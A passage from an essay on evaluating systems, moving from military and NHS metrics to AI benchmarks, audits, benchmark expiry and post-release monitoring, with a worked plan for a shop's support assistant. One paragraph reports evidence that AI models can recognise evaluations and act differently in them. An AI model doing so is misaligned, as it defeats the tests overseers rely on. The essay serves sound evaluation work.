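Schroden calls the system a "best practice", but the evidence is that Allen liked it, kept using it and acted on the results. This shows that he found it useful. Showing that the ratings were right would have required comparing them with later events. The commands were also rating their own work. Schroden accepts that critics might call this "grading their own homework", and says headquarters tried to compensate by asking several commands the same question. In mid-2013 the command dropped the ratings and kept the questions. The American services have not settled how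 to assess operations either, and the US military (2026) issued its latest guide in April.

Written judgment can also leave outsiders with less to examine. McChrystal wanted to publish his command's assessments, but his superiors overruled him. An American government watchdog had been publishing the NATO-led mission's estimates of how many districts the Afghan government and the Taliban controlled every quarter. In 2019 the mission stopped producing them. The figures were crude, and a commander with his own intelligence staff may have had little use for them, but members of Congress and journalists lost a regular series they could use to question official optimism.

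AI companies could easily adopt something like contextual assessment by asking experienced staff to read a model's work and describe where it succeeds and fails. This would reveal faults that nobody had thought to score. But if a developer published these descriptions instead of benchmark results, buyers would have to trust its account of its own product, so it would be better to publish them alongside the scores.

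### Where formulas do better than experts

Research in psychology gives another reason not to abandon formulas. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl distinguish two ways of making a prediction from a set of facts. In the clinical method, a person thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a formula or other fixed procedure combines them. For example, a parole board might discuss a prisoner's age, convictions and conduct, or give each one points and add them up.

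*Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) credits Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, with making the comparison between clinicians' predictions and those of formulas a central question in applied psychology. In 1954 he reviewed about 20 studies of outcomes such as success on parole, and the clinician did not do better than the formula in any of them. By the time of Grove and Meehl's review there were 136 studies, and the mechanical method was almost always as good or better. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), estimated that the mechanical method was about 10 per cent more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

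Inconsistency is one likely reason. A tired expert may give a conviction more weight on Friday than she did on Monday, whereas a formula always gives it the same weight. If her inconsistency is unrelated to her other errors, her typical error is

Total error = √(e² + c²)

Here e is the error the expert would make if she were perfectly consistent, and c is the extra scatter from her inconsistency. Suppose a formula is typically wrong by 8 points. An expert who uses the same facts in the same way, but with 6 points of inconsistency, will typically be wrong by 10. To match the formula, she would need enough knowledge that the formula lacks to reduce e from 8 to about 5.3.

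These studies do not justify the body count. A researcher can test a parole formula against records of who went back to prison. Commanders in Vietnam and Afghanistan had no agreed outcome against which to test their weights, so a formula could repeat the same mistake every month.

The research also leaves plenty of work for people. Some of the formulas' inputs are human judgments, such as an interviewer's ratings. Reviews suggest that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it. Allen's system used people for both, and his analysts read all the commands' ratings and explanations before deciding on an overall level.

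An AI evaluator could ask reviewers to judge separately whether a model's answer solved the problem, got its facts right and followed the company's policies. A fixed rule would then count the answer as a success only if it did all three. Reviewers who agreed on those three points could not reach different verdicts. But the rule would cover only the faults its designers had expected, so reviewers would also need a way to report anything else that alarmed them.

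### Several measures, each with a limit

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026), Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco propose a broader set of repairs for AI oversight. One is "metrics pluralism", which means using several measures that limit each other and keeping them separate. For software that selects job applicants, they suggest measuring how well it identifies suitable people, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether its performance holds up with new kinds of applicant.

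Suppose, with invented figures, that an update changes such a system as follows:

| Measure | Before | After | Lowest acceptable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants correctly identified | 70% | 82% | 65% |
| Selection rate of group B as a share of group A's | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Suitable applicants identified in a new region | 68% | 70% | 60% |
| Plain average of the three | 76.0% | 77.3% | None |

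The average rises, but the update fails because the second measure is now below its limit. A developer cannot make up for this by improving the first measure further.

Limits do not remove the need for judgment, because somebody has to decide that 85 per cent is acceptable and 80 is not. Ridgway made much the same objection to Drucker's list of eight measures. More measures also produce more false alarms. If a system has not changed, and each of ten independent measures has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly signalling a problem, the chance of at least one false alarm is

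1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

An evaluator can demand stronger evidence from each measure to avoid this, but real faults will then be harder to detect.

Using several measures also helps little if they share a fault. Gasser and colleagues give the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a mirror that was the wrong shape by just over two thousandths of a millimetre. Testers had checked the mirror on the ground, but their equipment had an error, and nobody had made an effective independent check. Repeating the test with the same equipment would have confirmed the wrong shape. If two AI benchmarks each miss a certain fault 20 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, both will miss it only 4 per cent of the time, but if they miss it for the same reason, the second adds nothing. A company should therefore choose tests with different formats, such as an automatically marked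 test and a review of actual conversations.

### Checks that nobody can prepare for

Bevan and Hood advised systematically auditing the data behind NHS targets and making inspections less predictable. A hospital that knows inspectors will examine its waiting times for eye surgery on 1 March can put those records in order and neglect the rest. If inspectors choose records at random from every department, the hospital is safe only if it keeps all of them accurate.

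A random check can also be fairly small. If a share f of the records is false and inspectors examine n of them, then

Chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of records are false, a sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false record. Outside audits seem to have improved crime recording in England and Wales.

Someone evaluating an AI model could write new questions after the developer has finished training it, or draw questions at random from a large private collection. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a test and change when the developer trains the next version, so fresh questions can give a fair result at least once. Gasser and colleagues describe AI models as adapting to a test while taking it, which is misleading for most benchmarks.

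When an evaluator uses surprise questions, a developer that gets a poor result may reasonably complain that the questions were harder than last year's. If the evaluator keeps the questions secret to reuse them, outsiders cannot check whether the complaint is justified. A good compromise is for the evaluator to publish each set of questions once it has stopped using them.

### Expiry dates for tests

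Gasser and colleagues also propose sunset clauses. Under such a clause, a benchmark would lose its official standing after a set period unless someone showed that it still measured what it was meant to measure. They list four warning signs that a benchmark is wearing out:

| Warning sign | What might be happening |
|---|---|
| Scores suddenly approach the maximum | Models have mastered the tasks, or have seen the answers |
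| Leading systems have almost the same score | The test can no longer separate them |
| Scores rise but results in use do not | Developers are improving something that users do not need |
| Test questions turn up in training data | Models may be remembering answers |

Evaluators usually respond to these signs by writing a harder test. Gasser and colleagues want them also to ask why they trusted the old one, which the management theorist Chris Argyris called double-loop learning. Suppose a bank uses a mathematics benchmark to choose software for its accountants, and every leading model gets full marks. The bank could look for harder problems. It could also ask whether its accountants had ever struggled with mathematics, and might find that most of their difficulties came from missing invoices.

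An expiry date fixed in advance would also make changes less suspicious. If Artificial Analysis had announced the date of its September 2026 revision a year ahead, outsiders would have had less reason to wonder whether GPT-6 Astra's result had influenced the timing.

The proposal has had little testing. Gasser and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical devices that use AI, under which a company sets out in advance how its device will change and how it will validate each change. The guidance is a good model for planning revisions, but it mainly concerns changes to the product, not the expiry of a test. Gasser and colleagues also go too far in treating the decay of every measure under pressure as inevitable. Some measures, such as a count of homicides, last much longer than others.

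Expiry can do harm if nobody has prepared a replacement, as the end of the police audits suggests. A new test also breaks the series of scores. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running both tests on the same models for a few months, though they then have to pay for both. An organisation that both sells a benchmark and decides whether it is still valid has a reason to renew it, which is why Gasser and colleagues want independent reviews and several evaluators with different interests.

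### Watching systems in use

Evaluators can also check a test against what happens after a system's release. In 2015 American regulators learned that Volkswagen had designed software to recognise an emissions test and change how the car ran during it. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed this, but measuring exhaust on the road could. Gasser and colleagues point to evidence that leading AI models can sometimes recognise when they are being evaluated. A model could then behave differently in a test even if nobody had designed it to cheat.

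In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement standards, published a report on monitoring AI systems after release. As Gasser and colleagues describe it, the report drew on experts from government, industry and universities and divided monitoring into six categories. The examples below are invented, and concern an AI assistant that answers a shop's customers:

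| NIST's category | What the shop could check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the assistant still solve customers' problems? |
| Operational | Does it answer quickly, even on busy days? |
| Human factors | Do staff approve its suggestions without reading them? |
| Security | Can a stranger trick it into revealing a customer's address? |
| Compliance | Do its refunds follow consumer law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Do assistants like it make it harder for people everywhere to reach a human? |

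These checks need different people. A security specialist can attack the assistant in an afternoon, but someone has to watch staff work to find out whether they have stopped reading its suggestions. No single shop could answer the last question, because it concerns the combined effect of many companies' decisions.

The report found that testing before release had become increasingly sophisticated, while monitoring afterwards remained underdeveloped and lacked established methods and even a common vocabulary. Organisations also put far more money and attention into testing. They therefore have little evidence about whether good test results lead to good results after release. The European Union's AI Act will require companies to monitor high-risk systems in use and report serious incidents, but that requirement doesn't settle which measurements are worth making.

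Monitoring always carries the risk that the system will harm someone before anyone notices the fault. It also takes staff time and may require people to read private conversations. The results can be hard to interpret. If complaints fall in February, the assistant may have improved, or the shop may have sold fewer goods after Christmas. Managers can also distort the figures, for example by making the complaint form harder to find.

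### A plan for a customer-support assistant

An invented case shows how a company might combine these repairs. An online kitchen appliance shop has an AI assistant that handles 40,000 conversations a month. The shop judges new versions by a benchmark of 500 simulated requests, in which a program checks whether the assistant took the right action, such as issuing a refund or changing an address. The current version scores 90 per cent.

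The shop first writes down its goal without mentioning the benchmark. A conversation succeeds if the assistant solves the customer's problem within the shop's rules and says nothing false that matters, and the customer doesn't need to contact the shop again about the same problem within 14 days.

Comparing this goal with the benchmark shows what is missing:

| What the benchmark leaves out | How the shop could check it |
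|---|---|
| Customers who explain the problem badly or change their minds | Read real conversations |
| A false statement alongside a correct action | Compare what the assistant said with the order record |
| Customers who have to come back | Look for further contact within 14 days |
| Customers who give up | Telephone some who went silent |
| Rare but dangerous advice | Search for conversations about gas, burning or electric shocks |

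The fourth row matters because a customer who gives up in frustration looks the same in the records as one whose problem is solved.

Each month the shop draws a random sample of conversations that ended at least 14 days earlier. Reviewers from outside the team that built the assistant answer the same yes-or-no questions about each one, without seeing the assistant's benchmark score. They don't simply give an overall impression, because impressions misled the developers in METR's first trial. The margin of error for a success rate p in a sample of n conversations is about

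Margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If about 80 per cent of conversations succeed and each review takes six minutes, the shop has these options:

| Conversations reviewed | Margin of error (95%) | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 10 hours |
| 400 | ±3.9 points | 40 hours |
| 1,600 | ±2.0 points | 160 hours |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as much work. The shop chooses 400 for its monthly check. A second reviewer independently reads 100 of these, because the margin of error accounts only for sampling error, not for reviewers' mistakes. If the reviewers disagree on more than ten, the shop rewrites the questions before it trusts the results.

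A random sample of 400 is too small to find rare dangers reliably. If the assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, the sample has only a 33 per cent chance of including an example. The shop therefore reads another 200 conversations from the 2,000 or so each month that mention gas, burning or electric shocks. If all 40 of the month's dangerous conversations are among those 2,000, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 98 per cent. The shop keeps these results out of the average because they come from unusually risky conversations. If it confirms even one case, it sends all such questions to human staff until it has fixed the fault.

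Suppose the reviewers find that 78 per cent of conversations succeed. The shop should stop using the benchmark's 90 per cent to plan its staffing, because that figure implies 4,000 failures a month and the reviewers' figure implies 8,800. But if the benchmark score is always about 12 points too high, the shop can still use it to tell which of two versions is better, just as a consistently inflated body count could still have shown a trend.

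The rule for retiring the score should therefore compare changes in the score with changes in the real outcome, as medical researchers do when they validate a surrogate endpoint. Before the next update, the shop decides that a gain of 5 points on the benchmark should come with a gain of at least 2.5 points in successful conversations. It will retire the score if the whole 95 per cent interval for the gain in successful conversations lies below 2.5.

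The new version scores 95 per cent, a gain of 5 points. The shop assigns customers at random to the old or the new version, and reviewers read an equal number of conversations from each. The margin for the difference between the two success rates is

Margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

With the same success rates, the decision depends on how many conversations they read:

| Reviewed per version | Old version | New version | 95% interval for the gain | Decision |
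|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 78% | 77% | −6.8 to 4.8 points | Keep reviewing |
| 1,600 | 78% | 77% | −3.9 to 1.9 points | Retire the score |

The larger comparison takes 320 hours of reading, too much for every small change, so the shop saves it for updates that would replace the whole model. It fixes the sample size beforehand, because reviewers who keep checking the results and stop as soon as the score fails will retire good benchmarks too often. Even without this mistake, a benchmark whose 5-point gain really brings 2.5 more points of success has about a 2.5 per cent chance of failing each comparison. The shop also sets the benchmark to expire after 12 months, when it needs a new comparison even if nothing seems wrong.

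The shop stops using the score to approve updates and looks for the cause. Its reviewers might find that the new version issues refunds more reliably but tells customers the money will arrive the next day. It takes five days, so many of them write in again. The benchmark checks only that the refund went through. The shop could add a check on the dates the assistant gives, then test the revised benchmark on the next major update before relying on it again.
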